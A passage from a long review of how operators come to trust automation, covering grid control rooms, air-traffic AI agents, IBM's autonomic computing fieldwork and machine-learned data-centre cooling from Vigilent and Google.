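Suppose a data centre adds software that starts a standby chiller whenever the water gets too warm. On the high-reliability view, this is a useful extra layer of protection if staff understand it, practise without it and can overrule it. On Perrow's view, it also creates a new connection between a sensor and a chiller, so a false reading can start a machine that a contractor is repairing before anyone can stop it. Perrow's argument supports building a simpler plant with more slack, while the high-reliability research supports preparing people better.

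A record of safe operation cannot easily settle the matter, because Perrow expected accidents to be rare and 20 years without one are consistent with both views. Similarly, a year without incident under an optimiser gives little information about the unusual combination of faults that most worries a facility operator.

### Grid controllers in California

The most relevant fieldwork for data centres was at the California Independent System Operator, or Cal-ISO. It manages about 80% of the state's grid, according to Comstock's, a California business magazine, but does not own it. Schulman and Roe, in *High Reliability Management*, studied its control room over several years. California had recently broken up its electricity industry, so the controllers had to balance supply and demand using power stations that belonged to other companies. Either theory would have predicted trouble. A crisis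 in 2001 did bring rolling blackouts on six days, but they lasted no more than 30 hours in total. The lost electricity was equivalent to less than an hour's supply for each household in the state.

Schulman and Roe attributed this to the controllers' ability to improvise. A nuclear plant achieves steady output by keeping its inputs steady and following standard procedures. Grid controllers cannot control the weather, distant fires or demand, so they keep the output steady by varying their own methods. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017) sets out four ways of working, which depend on how stable the grid is and how many options remain. The last column of the table gives possible parallels in a cooling plant.

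| Mode | Conditions | What grid controllers do | Possible parallel in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just in case | Stable, with many options | Explore options before they need them | Test the standby pump on a mild day |
| Just in time | Unstable, with many options | Invent or combine options as events unfold | Rebalance the chillers as the computing load jumps |
| Just for now | Unstable, with few options | Take risky temporary measures | Run the last working chiller harder than usual |
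| Just this way | Emergency, with almost no options | Impose a single plan on everyone connected to the grid | Ask tenants to shut down their machines |

For controllers, a crisis starts when they run short of options or can no longer recognise the pattern of events, which is earlier than for the public, who see a crisis when the lights go out. Controllers also judge reliability by the next failure rather than by past successes, which helps to explain why a vendor's list of successful sites may not reassure an experienced operator. The head of a utility's distribution unit said "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way" when explaining its quick recovery after the 1989 San Francisco earthquake.

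Cal-ISO then introduced two automated systems that changed this work. Schulman (2015) described both in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. One, the Real-Time Market Application (RTMA), arrived in 2004. Every five minutes it calculated the cheapest way to balance the grid and sent instructions to power stations. One of its stated aims was to reduce controllers' use of judgement. Some early errors were obvious, such as an instruction for 5 million megawatts, more than 100 times the state's demand. Later errors were harder to spot. Controllers could no longer follow the reasons for some instructions, and power-station staff complained that their output targets had become more erratic.

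The controllers left RTMA on but entered demand forecasts they had adjusted to make it produce the instructions they wanted. Its engineers noticed these workarounds and used them to tune the software. Facility operators could similarly make an optimiser cool harder by entering a higher heat forecast than they really expect. In both cases, the hours under automatic control would overstate how far the operators rely on the software's judgement.

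The Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade (MRTU) went further by automating a day-ahead electricity market with about 3,000 pricing points and estimating the state of the whole grid. Its designers converted the controllers' contingency plans into if–then rules, but they could not include the controllers' ability to deal with situations that no plan covered. Cal-ISO introduced the whole system at once, so staff could not go back to the old method for one part of the job.

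The controllers complained that a difference of one megawatt, too small for them to detect, could now have large effects. One said that MRTU "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving nothing to help with except the reserves. They also had to spend more time watching the software that was supposed to free their attention. Project managers had said that the control room would rise to the occasion. The controllers agreed that it had, but said that the effort "went on too long". Both systems took away things the controllers used in emergencies: spare capacity, an understanding of what was happening and the option of going back. Their objections were therefore more than attachment to their old jobs. *Reliable Infrastructure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that new software introduced too early has burdened control rooms for decades and left operators to invent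 workarounds.

A similar conflict arises when a cooling optimiser saves energy by using warmer water, which leaves less spare capacity. Its settings can reduce the average cost and still leave a smaller margin than the operator rightly wants. An agreed reserve of cooling capacity that the software may never use would address this better than an explanation of each setpoint.

Schulman proposed that automation improves reliability when there are few variables to control, conditions change little, and the task needs fast action with fast feedback. The risks grow when there are many variables, conditions vary widely, and predicting the system takes experience. He also suggested that automation should act quickly to reach a safe state when people would be too slow, and that other actions should slow down to the speed of human judgement. His evidence comes from observation and comments in one control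 room, which explain the controllers' resistance well but do not show how much either system changed the risk of a blackout.

### Air-traffic controllers and the limits of a tool

Air-traffic controllers in the UK still make every decision themselves. Their software warns of possible conflicts between aircraft but does not suggest what to do, so it automates less of the decision than a cooling system in advisory mode. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air-traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that could automate more. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, did fieldwork for the project to learn how controllers trust the tools they already have. They observed two operations rooms and simulator training, and recorded discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

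The controllers used tools that they did not fully trust. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were never real, and that a controller had to "get good at weeding out" the false ones. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but had learned to be careful in situations where it had been misleading before. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is strong and weak its "trust contours". It resembles what Lee and See call specificity, but it belongs partly to the team. Controllers watch how colleagues use a tool, ask why and pass on tips. Each watch, a group that works the same shifts, has its own habits. Four shift teams in a data centre might therefore use the same optimiser in four different ways, and a survey that averaged their answers would not show these differences.

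Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool does not have to be perfect, as long as operators can learn where it fails and know what to do when it does. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a review of 236 articles, also reports that information about a system's limits and likely failures can increase acceptance. But the controllers had years to learn the limits of fairly stable tools. An optimiser that keeps retraining itself, or that a vendor updates every month, may change before the shift teams have learned its weaknesses.

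Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two of the Bluebird agents as if they were trainees. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises, based on legal requirements. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in a digital twin and kept the examination exercises hidden from the agents. Instructors watched each agent control traffic in three half-hour runs and reported on each, and a certified assessor made the final judgement. The agent Hawk followed rules derived from interviews with experts, while Falcon used optimisation to search for efficient flight paths.

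| Agent and date of test | Skills it passed | Skills it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Safety, planning and controlling |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

The safety grades show that the experts wanted agents to ensure that aircraft would stay apart. Aircraft on the course must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon never broke this rule, but it failed because in several situations it had not ensured separation. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe without any further instruction, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds, so an agent that relies on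 correcting its plan a minute later does not meet this standard.

The same standard would be demanding for a cooling optimiser. Software that holds an aisle at 26.5°C all night, within a limit of 27°C, would still fail an equivalent test if losing one pump or the software itself would immediately push the temperature past the limit. A facility operator who switches off an optimiser that has never broken a limit may be applying such a rule without stating it.

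After the first round of tests, developers used the assessor's comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier. Asking operators to write down why they would fail a system may therefore be more useful than asking whether they trust it. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. Their grades were reasonably consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 between instructors, and were no less consistent for agents than for trainees.

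Instructors gave Hawk better marks than Falcon for controlling, partly because its methods looked like those they teach. This could be a preference for the familiar, but a person who has to take over in a hurry will manage better if they recognise how the traffic is arranged. The study measured competence, and none of the instructors had to rely on an agent with real aircraft, so a pass would not prove that controllers would accept one.

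Grid companies have already put some AI advice into service. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a transmission company's control room that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. This leaves them more room for judgement than a single recommendation would, and the Californian controllers would probably have welcomed it. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US energy laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), presents eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with simulations and could help operators who face 1,000 alarms an hour. Both papers describe designs, so they are better evidence of what developers think operators need than of what operators will rely on.

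Shipping offers some direct evidence of what operators want. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports a survey of maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Respondents valued help with making decisions and keeping track of the situation, but worried about unreliable AI, overreliance and the loss of expertise. Their trust ratings stayed much the same across scenarios, while their ratings of the explanations varied. A single trust score could therefore hide differences in how well an explanation works from one situation to another.

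### How far this applies to data centres

Schulman lists the conditions that high-reliability organisations share: continuous demand, little tolerance of failure and few chances to learn by trial and error. Most data centres meet all three. The public does not dread a data centre failure as it does a nuclear disaster, so there is less outside pressure to pay for spare staff and constant training.

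Facility operators also need no licence, unlike air-traffic controllers and US grid controllers, and this affects the software as well as the staff. Carvell and colleagues could examine their agents because a regulator had already approved a definition of competent work. A data-centre company that wanted to examine an optimiser would have to write that definition itself, perhaps with its most experienced shift engineers as examiners. Until it does, engineers at the same site may apply different standards when deciding whether to leave the system on.

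Commercial tenants make a colocation site more like Cal-ISO than like a nuclear plant. De Bruijne drew on field studies, including more than 130 interviews, of water, electricity and mobile-telephone networks in which several companies had to provide one service together. The companies' interests conflicted and none had all the information, but the service stayed about as reliable as before because control-room staff improvised more. A facility operator at a colocation site may also lack information, such as when a tenant will start a heavy job. Grid controllers can order blackouts to save the rest of the system, but a facility operator usually cannot switch off a tenant's computers and so has more reason to protect the spare cooling capacity. *An Interconnectivity Framework for Analyzing and Demarcating Real-Time Operations Across Critical Infrastructures* adds that it is unclear how a safety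 culture can grow across separate organisations, so good habits among the facility staff may not reach the tenant or the software vendor.

Schulman's conditions for useful automation favour direct control of a cooling plant by software on an ordinary day. The plant has far fewer variables than a grid with 3,000 pricing points, the weather changes slowly, and sensors show the effect of a new setpoint within minutes. The conditions are less favourable during a restart after a power cut, or when a fault occurs during maintenance, because the plant changes rapidly and handling it depends much more on experience. Operators who accept the software for routine work and take over in these situations would be following the evidence, provided they still practise.

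The largest difference is that a cloud company can sometimes shift work away from a failing building, which an airport or a power station cannot do. This makes it safer to test an optimiser at one site first. However, moving the work depends on other software and networks. Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2015) give hidden software failures and dependence on other companies' infrastructure as reasons why digital risks may differ from those of traditional high-reliability organisations. A company that installed the same optimiser everywhere would also lose some of the protection of having several sites, because one software error could disable the sites that were meant to cover for each other.

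## System administrators and self-managing computers, 2001 to 2010

System administrators had a dispute about automation in the 2000s, when IBM proposed to automate most of their work. The company's researchers visited data centres to find out what that work involved, and made the first detailed studies of how data-centre staff decide which tools to trust. They observed people who run computers, not cooling plant, so some findings apply to facility operators better than others.

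### The promise of autonomic computing

Paul Horn, head of IBM's research division, launched the programme with a manifesto, IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2001), which argued that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments contained more than 30 million lines of code, and by some estimates a world with a billion people online would need over 200 million IT workers. Horn took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. In one of his scenarios, software did over 95% of system administration. He also wanted systems to hide their complexity. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* reported that research leaders at other large computer companies accepted his account of the problem but agreed less about the solution.

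Kephart and Chess described systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). A program called an autonomic manager would monitor a component, analyse the readings, plan a response and carry it out. If a website slowed down, for example, the manager might trace the delay to overloaded servers and add a spare. The administrator would only set the goal, such as a maximum loading time. Kephart and Chess expected people to make fewer errors this way, but warned that an error in a goal would do more damage and be very hard to trace. They also wanted psychologists to help people build trust in the systems.

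They thought automation should arrive in stages. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, set out five.

| Level | What the software does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Produces separate data for each component | Set up, monitor and replace each component |
| 2. Managed | Gathers the data on a few consoles | Analyse the data and act |
| 3. Predictive | Recognises patterns and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions |
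| 4. Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Check performance against service-level agreements |
| 5. Autonomic | Follows business policies across the whole system | Set and change the policies |

Level 3 corresponds to advisory mode and level 4 to direct control. Ganek and Corbi predicted that companies would move from level 3 to level 4 as the technology improved and people grew more comfortable with its advice, but they had no evidence about how administrators respond to advice.

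IBM's database product DB2 was already following this route. Its Index Advisor, released in 1999, recommended indexes, the lookup structures that speed up searches. In *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, Lohman (2004) listed earning the database administrator's trust as part of the approach. The administrator still made the final decision, although the long-term goal was complete automation. The next version of DB2, however, was to collect statistics about its data in the background without the administrator's approval. Only the indexes began with recommendations, possibly because a poor set of indexes can slow down a whole application, while a badly timed statistics run does little lasting harm.

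### Watching administrators at work

IBM's researchers soon realised how little they knew about the job they were supposed to automate. Hrebec and Stiber had surveyed 54 administrators, who reported that there was much about their own systems they did not understand (*A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness*, 2001). But nobody at IBM had a detailed account of an administrator's working day. Eben Haber, one of the researchers, recalled in a conference talk to administrators that you cannot automate something unless you know what it is (*System Administrators in the Wild!*, 2010).

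Barrett, Maglio and colleagues (2004), in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, observed database and web administrators at large service centres in the United States. On each visit, which lasted three to five days, two researchers usually followed one administrator per day, one taking notes while the other filmed. They collected nearly 200 hours of video. Kandogan, Haber and colleagues (2009) report in *Studying Reactive, Risky, Complex, Long-Spanning, and Collaborative Work* that the wider project grew to 16 visits and more than 30 people. They found it much easier to get permission to film IBM employees than anyone else, so the recordings may reflect one company's habits.

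Administrators could change live systems only during short maintenance windows, and sometimes spent a week preparing to type a few commands. At one site they rehearsed changes in a sandbox with no data, then on a test system with sample data, and then on a staging server that exactly copied the live one. This let them check that a change worked, practise dealing with problems and time each step.

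A database administrator, whom the researchers call Christine, had to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike sat beside her with the notes and scripts he had used the last time. They rehearsed the move on a series of test servers, changing the server names in the scripts by hand for each one. Before the final rehearsal, they accidentally deleted a semicolon while making one of these edits, and the script produced errors. They stopped it, but several of its commands had already run.

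Christine and Mike thought the script had created a faulty table. When they tried to delete it, they got error messages that seemed to point to a typing mistake, so they consulted the documentation and tried many other commands. It took them a long time to realise that the table had never existed. Returning the system to its starting point took over an hour.

No customer was affected, because this was a rehearsal. But Barrett and colleagues thought that self-managing systems would make such preparation more important. Administrators can already mistype commands, and when they set policies instead, the computer may also apply those policies in ways they didn't intend, with changes that may spread across many components. The researchers recommended realistic test systems, an easy way to undo changes and a warning before any irreversible step.

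Facility operators have fewer chances than system administrators to rehearse changes. Their closest equivalent to a staging server is a digital twin, which will not include a fault that nobody has modelled. Changes also take longer to undo in a cooling plant. An operator can restore the old setpoint in seconds, but the water takes longer to return to its old temperature.

A delay before a command runs can give people time to catch mistakes. Haber described how Christine once scheduled an offline backup, which would have shut down the database, when she wanted an online one. The two commands differed by one character. Because she had entered the command in crontab, a file of scheduled tasks, she had time to correct it before it ran. Haber's group first thought crontab was a crazy way to start a backup, then noticed that few graphical tools give people time to change their minds. The delay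 has the same effect as the veto period at level 6 of Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. Cooling software could also wait a few minutes before applying an unusual setpoint, usually with little effect on energy use.

### Situation awareness and interruptions

Barrett and colleagues defined situation awareness as knowing what a system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. They describe an operator who reformatted a backup disk, assuming there was a second backup, which had in fact failed long before and never been repaired. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and the company lost a significant amount of data.

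The administrators did not expect to understand a whole system. They moved quickly between tools and asked colleagues who knew the other parts. In one case a misconfigured firewall blocked traffic between two servers, and a simple drawing of the connections would have saved hours of work. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted software to give a clear overview in normal conditions and any level of detail when something went wrong. This conflicts with Horn's wish to hide complexity, because an administrator who has to repair a server needs to know which one sent a page, even though a web user may never need to.

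Administrators rarely finished a task without interruption. In three troubleshooting episodes, they spent about 25% of their time on obstacles outside the original problem, such as finding the person who could grant access to a server. They often had several similar windows open and might type a command into the wrong one. One group joked that it had a standing award for whoever had done this most recently. Barrett and colleagues feared that autonomic systems would make the problem worse, because one administrator would supervise storage, networks and databases that different teams had previously managed. A remote analyst who oversees cooling at several data centres faces a similar risk.

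### From recommendation to automation

Barrett and colleagues suggested that new automation should first make recommendations, and that companies should let it act by itself once administrators were comfortable applying those recommendations. Ganek and Corbi had already proposed this order, but Barrett and colleagues based it on how data-centre staff worked. While the software only makes recommendations, administrators can test its choices on a copy of the system and compare them with their own before they let it decide.

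They did not test this advice, and it does not resolve the hardest problem: administrators may become comfortable because the software is good or because they have stopped checking it. Their comfort is therefore weak evidence that their trust is well calibrated. The software's good advice on ordinary days also does not show how it would handle rare failures, so a site would need to decide in advance which situations the software must handle well before it takes control, much as the air-traffic instructors did with their examination exercises.

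Barrett and colleagues also warned against distancing administrators from the workings of systems they would still be responsible for. This risk remains after a successful move to direct control, and it resembles Bainbridge's worry about lost skill.

### Trust between people during a fault

Administrators had to decide how far to trust other people as well as their tools. Eser Kandogan and Paul Maglio wrote a 2003 paper on the role of trust in troubleshooting, and in one case the group recorded, misplaced confidence in one person's account delayed a repair for hours.

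Haber describes an administrator called George who had to connect a new web server, through a firewall, to an authentication server, which checks who may use a site. During setup, he entered a port number for what he thought was traffic from the web server to the authentication server. The traffic went the other way, and the firewall blocked it.

The system's architect spent about 40 minutes on the phone with George but had no access to the live machine, so he or she could only suggest commands and listen to George describe the results. A technical-support specialist had the same limitation. George saw evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit his understanding of the system. His colleague Thad, who had his own access, found the solution and then had to convince George that it was right.

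Maglio, Kandogan and Haber, in *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration*, identify establishing common ground, a shared understanding of the problem, as one of the main challenges of such work. Adding advisers did not help George while they all relied on his account. A facility operator who checks an optimiser's temperature reading against a dashboard can have the same problem. If both get their data from one faulty sensor, their agreement does not confirm the temperature, and somebody has to check a separate thermometer.

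### Why administrators preferred command lines

Many administrators typed commands into a text window even when they had a graphical tool for the job. Takayama and Kandogan (2006) surveyed about 100 administrators about this in *Trust as an underlying factor of system administrator interface choice*. According to Kandogan, Haber and colleagues, respondents rated the command-line and graphical tools they regularly used, and gave command lines significantly higher scores for trustworthiness, reliability, robustness, accuracy and speed. The survey also covered ease of use and likeability, but in their summary they do not report such an advantage for either.

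The survey borrowed questions from research on trust between colleagues. That research distinguishes cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that someone is competent and dependable, from trust based on emotional ties. Administrators' answers pointed to cognition-based trust, which suggests that they would be hard to win over with a friendlier interface alone.

Some administrators in the field studies trusted command-line tools more than graphical ones. One told Barrett and colleagues that command-line tools seemed "the most truthful", and that graphical ones had more bugs and updated less often. *Work Practices of System Administrators* (Velasquez and Weisband, 2008) describes someone who completed a task in a graphical tool and then checked it from the command line, in case the tool was showing old stored information. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar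 way, because it did not show the valve's actual position.

Administrators also had practical reasons to prefer command lines, which made it easier to write scripts that repeat a series of commands automatically and to work on several machines at once. Some servers had no graphics. Many administrators were willing to automate their work and wrote their own scripts to monitor servers and send alarms. They said they were confident in tools that they had used for a long time, or that they or a respected colleague had written. When first installed, a vendor's cooling optimiser has neither advantage, though facility operators who help to write its safety constraints may feel that part of it is theirs.

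### Four attributes that mattered

Velasquez and Weisband shadowed one administrator for two days, interviewed six and reviewed 29 earlier studies to list what administrators need from their tools. One interviewee dropped any tool that failed even once. With a third researcher, they then tested the list in a larger survey.

Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova (2008), in *Designing Tools for System Administrators*, recruited 125 administrators with an average of 12 years' experience, mostly through professional message boards. Each administrator rated the tool they used most often. The researchers then fitted a structural model, a set of linked equations that estimates how some ratings predict others. In the model, a tool's attributes affect its perceived quality, which affects satisfaction, then usefulness and ease of use, and finally the person's attitude to using it.

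Only four attributes were statistically significant: accuracy, verification, reliability and credibility. Accuracy is whether the tool's information is correct. Verification is information about the outcome of earlier actions, not just a log of the commands. Reliability is dependable operation, and credibility is the attribute closest to trust.

| Rating to be predicted | Predictors and path coefficients | Variation explained |
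|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Accuracy 0.58, verification 0.22 | 55% |
| System quality | Credibility 0.38, reliability 0.36 | 75% |
| Satisfaction with information | Information quality 0.61, satisfaction with system 0.29 | 74% |
| Satisfaction with system | System quality 0.81 | 67% |
| Ease of use | Satisfaction with system 0.66 | 44% |
| Usefulness | Satisfaction with information 0.53, ease of use 0.22 | 48% |
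| Attitude to using the tool | Ease of use 0.50, usefulness 0.40 | 63% |

A path coefficient measures how strongly one rating goes with another when the other predictors in the same row stay fixed. It is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. The coefficient of 0.58 means that people who rated their tool one standard deviation higher for accuracy tended to rate its information quality 0.58 of a standard deviation higher.

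To measure the link between an attribute and whether people like using the tool, we can multiply the coefficients along each route between them and add the results. For credibility, the main route runs through system quality, satisfaction with the system and ease of use, and contributes about 0.10 (0.38 × 0.81 × 0.66 × 0.50). Two smaller routes through usefulness raise the total to 0.14, compared with 0.08 for accuracy. The four attributes explain ratings of quality well, but each has only a modest link with whether people like using the tool.

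Speed, flexibility, scripting and situation awareness were not statistically significant, although the fieldwork had suggested that they mattered. Respondents rated the importance of situation awareness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. With 125 people and many overlapping attributes, the survey could easily have missed a real effect, so these results don't justify leaving such features out.

A more serious limitation is that everyone rated a tool they already used, so the survey could not measure what makes administrators adopt or reject a tool. It left out tools they had abandoned after a single failure, and reliability might have mattered more if those had been included. People who like a familiar tool may also rate it highly on everything. The survey covered administrators' tools in general, so it cannot show how much autonomy administrators would accept in a tool.

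Verification is still useful for cooling control. When an optimiser raises the chilled-water setpoint to 15°C, its log shows only that it sent the command. An operator also needs to see that the valves moved, the water reached 15°C and the air entering the servers stayed within limits.

### What written rules left to people

Autonomic computing depended on policies, the written goals and rules that software would follow. Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Policy-based IT Automation*, examined how people used policies. They observed a storage architect as he handled a customer's request for four terabytes of space. His policy was to give each customer the performance and reliability they would get if they had the whole shared system to themselves, but it did not specify how much performance was enough.

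Ryan checked the request against a database that the storage devices filled in automatically. The hardware identifier of the customer's server matched, but its name differed by one letter. He chose the customer's version, knowing that the database sometimes recorded the name of a network zone instead of the server's. He could also inspect the devices if he was still unsure. If he was right, a rule that always preferred the automatic record would have given the wrong answer.

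Kandogan and colleagues concluded that people often leave policies vague on purpose, because the right action depends on circumstances. Policies can also conflict or need overriding, so automated systems have to recognise where they need human judgement and hand over smoothly. In a data centre, a safety constraint of 27°C is easy to program, but an instruction to avoid unnecessary changes on an important day for a tenant is not, because somebody has to decide which days are important and which changes can wait.

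Administrators also need permission to change shared systems. At a storage centre in the IBM study, a limit on network connections prevented a customer from seeing its new storage, and fixing this meant restarting some equipment. The restart affected 50 or 60 servers running different applications, and getting everyone's approval took a week and a half to two weeks. Software that diagnosed the fault in seconds would have saved little of that time.

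### What became of the programme

Haber told his audience that by 2010 IBM still sold no "autonomic systems", although it had automated and improved many parts of its products. He thought automation had only kept pace with complexity, because it allowed companies to build more complicated systems.

Haber compared administrators with flight engineers, who monitored the systems on passenger jets until automation replaced them in the 1980s. Aircraft of one model are nearly identical, change slowly and operate within well-defined limits, whereas corporate computer systems vary far more and change faster. Cooling plants fall between the two, since they change slowly but each site has its own mix of equipment. Cooling was therefore perhaps a better candidate for self-management than the computers it served.

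He thought the main barrier was that organisations do not write their goals in a form that machines can follow. He believed that full autonomy would have to wait for software that could understand human language. Language-model agents later made such software feasible.

Later work supports several of the findings. Google had its cooling software recommend changes before letting it control the cooling directly, which is the order Barrett and colleagues had advised. The air-traffic controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield studied learned where their tools failed, as Ryan did with his database. Jieun Lee's results on display errors also support the view that accurate information is important.

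The preference for command lines has not held up as a general rule. Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog (2019), in *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?*, surveyed 300 administrators who had worked with firewalls, and only 32% preferred command lines. The survey covered preferences for one kind of task, so it does not contradict the earlier ratings of trustworthiness. Administrators may also have changed their minds because graphical tools, which they had once distrusted as inaccurate, had become more accurate since 2006.

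## Machine-learned cooling, from advice to direct control, since 2008

In 2008, while IBM was trying to automate system administration, the company now called Vigilent began with software that controlled air handlers. In 2016 Google introduced software that advised its facility operators on cooling, and in 2018 it announced that the software was running the cooling itself. Almost everything known about how staff responded comes from the companies that built these systems, so the evidence about energy use is much better than the evidence about operators' trust.

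### Vigilent and the sceptical contractor

The California Franchise Tax Board, a state tax agency, hosted an early trial from August 2008 to April 2009, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Control with Wireless Sensor Technology and Airflow Management* (2009). The room's air handlers could remove nearly six times as much heat as its computers produced. Data centres tend to overcool because each air handler measures only the air returning to it, according to Bell and Federspiel's *Demonstration of Datacenter Automation Software and Hardware (DASH)* (2009). Operators can't tell from that reading how warm the air is at the hottest server, so they choose a low setpoint to be safe.

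The project team put sensors at 46 points in front of the servers and connected them to software that changed setpoints and switched air handlers on and off. The software cut the energy used to move air by 59.6% and the site's total energy use by 15.2%, while 97% of temperature readings stayed below the top of the recommended range. Later, the team hung curtains to contain the hot air, but gaps in the racks let some of it leak back, so the software ran more air handlers. Anyone who saw only the extra air handlers might have blamed the software, but the number running fell again once staff filled the gaps.

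Cliff Federspiel, who co-wrote that report, founded Vigilent and described its software to the podcast host Eric Bell in *E10*. The software uses machine learning to estimate how much each cooling unit affects the temperature in each part of a room, and sometimes changes a setting to test the effect. The model can be wrong. It might predict that a change to one cooling unit will make the room 40 degrees hotter. The software draws the estimated effects on a map, so facility operators can spot such errors by comparing the map with what they know about the room. This gives them what Lee and See call a process ground for trust.

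Federspiel also told Bell about an early customer, a technology company whose building-management contractor did not want the software turned on. The contractor took his objections to the company's director of operations. On a call, Federspiel answered them one by one, promised to have someone from Vigilent on hand, and said they would go back to the old controls if anything happened. These promises persuaded the director to have the software switched on before the contractor trusted it. Afterwards the contractor wrote, "I would have never believed this if I hadn't seen it".

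A large financial company came to accept Vigilent's software for a different reason. Some of its staff were uneasy about the software until a fault flooded the building management system with alarms. The director of operations had to brief more than 400 people at regular intervals, and he told Federspiel that Vigilent's display was the only one he could still use. The incident showed the value of the software's monitoring, which is separate from how well it controls the cooling.

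These are a founder's stories about customers he won over. The US Department of Energy's *Novel Data Center Cooling and Control Save Energy and Optimize Utility* reports that the system saved more than 2.3 million kilowatt-hours a year across eight Californian state data centres. Siemens' *Vigilent*, a page from a company that sells the technology, lists over 1,000 deployments in 27 countries. Neither figure measures safety. If a vendor says its software has never caused an outage, a buyer would still need to know how often staff had to switch it off, how often temperatures went over the limit, and who decided what had caused each incident.

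### Google's recommendations

Google's first system gave advice. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would not push the plant past its limits.

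The team turned the system's recommendations on and off in a live data centre, and PUE fell when they were on and rose again when they were off. Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. That would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17, for example. Switching back and forth is a fairer test than comparing one year with the next, but the published graph covers a single typical day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the result because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

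By 2018, according to Gamble and Gao, the operators had learned some better practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Google then moved from advice to direct control. IBM's researchers had recommended that order in 2004, but Google's operators gave workload as their reason for the change.

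### Google's direct control, step by step

The new system repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in Google's cloud took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded any combination that it was unsure about or that would break a safety constraint, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
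4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a separate set of limits and then applied them.

Facility operators defined the limits in the third step, and they could leave automatic control at any time. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The right-hand column of the table adds what each one needs to work.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
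| Uncertainty estimates | Remove actions the software is unsure about | Estimates that hold up in unfamiliar conditions |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site | Limits that cover the real dangers |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects a broken safety constraint | Accurate sensors |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state if a constraint is broken | A neutral state that is safe at that moment |
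| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Enough time to change gradually |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | A working network, or quick detection of a break |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when the software is off | Rules that staff have kept up to date |
| Human override | Takes priority over any automated action | Staff who notice the problem and know what to do |

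Google also restricted the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. At launch, the plant needed 12% less energy for each unit of cooling than it had in the past. Nine months later, it needed about 30% less than the same baseline.

Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. That is plausible, but the published line is a twelve-month running average and the system had been in control for less than a year, so some of the rise may come from the averaging. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016, which was a cut in total cooling energy in an on-off test.

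Gamble and Gao do not measure operators' trust or report how often operators overrode the software, left automatic control or saw it fail over. They name one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who was impressed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an MIT Technology Review article, Google's vice president for data centres, Joe Kava, says that managers had trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about the new one, though he was speaking for people several levels below him. Electronics Cooling (2018), a trade publication, noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished, and outsiders still cannot tell how often operators switched the software off.

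*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* also quotes Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data-centre energy, who put cooling at around 10% of a site's energy use. At that share, a 30% saving on cooling would cut the site's total use by 3%. The US Department of Energy gives a range of 25 to 40% for cooling and air handling, so the same saving would cut the total by roughly 8 to 12%. Operators at efficient sites therefore get much less benefit from accepting a new risk than operators at wasteful ones do.

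### Field tests in two other buildings

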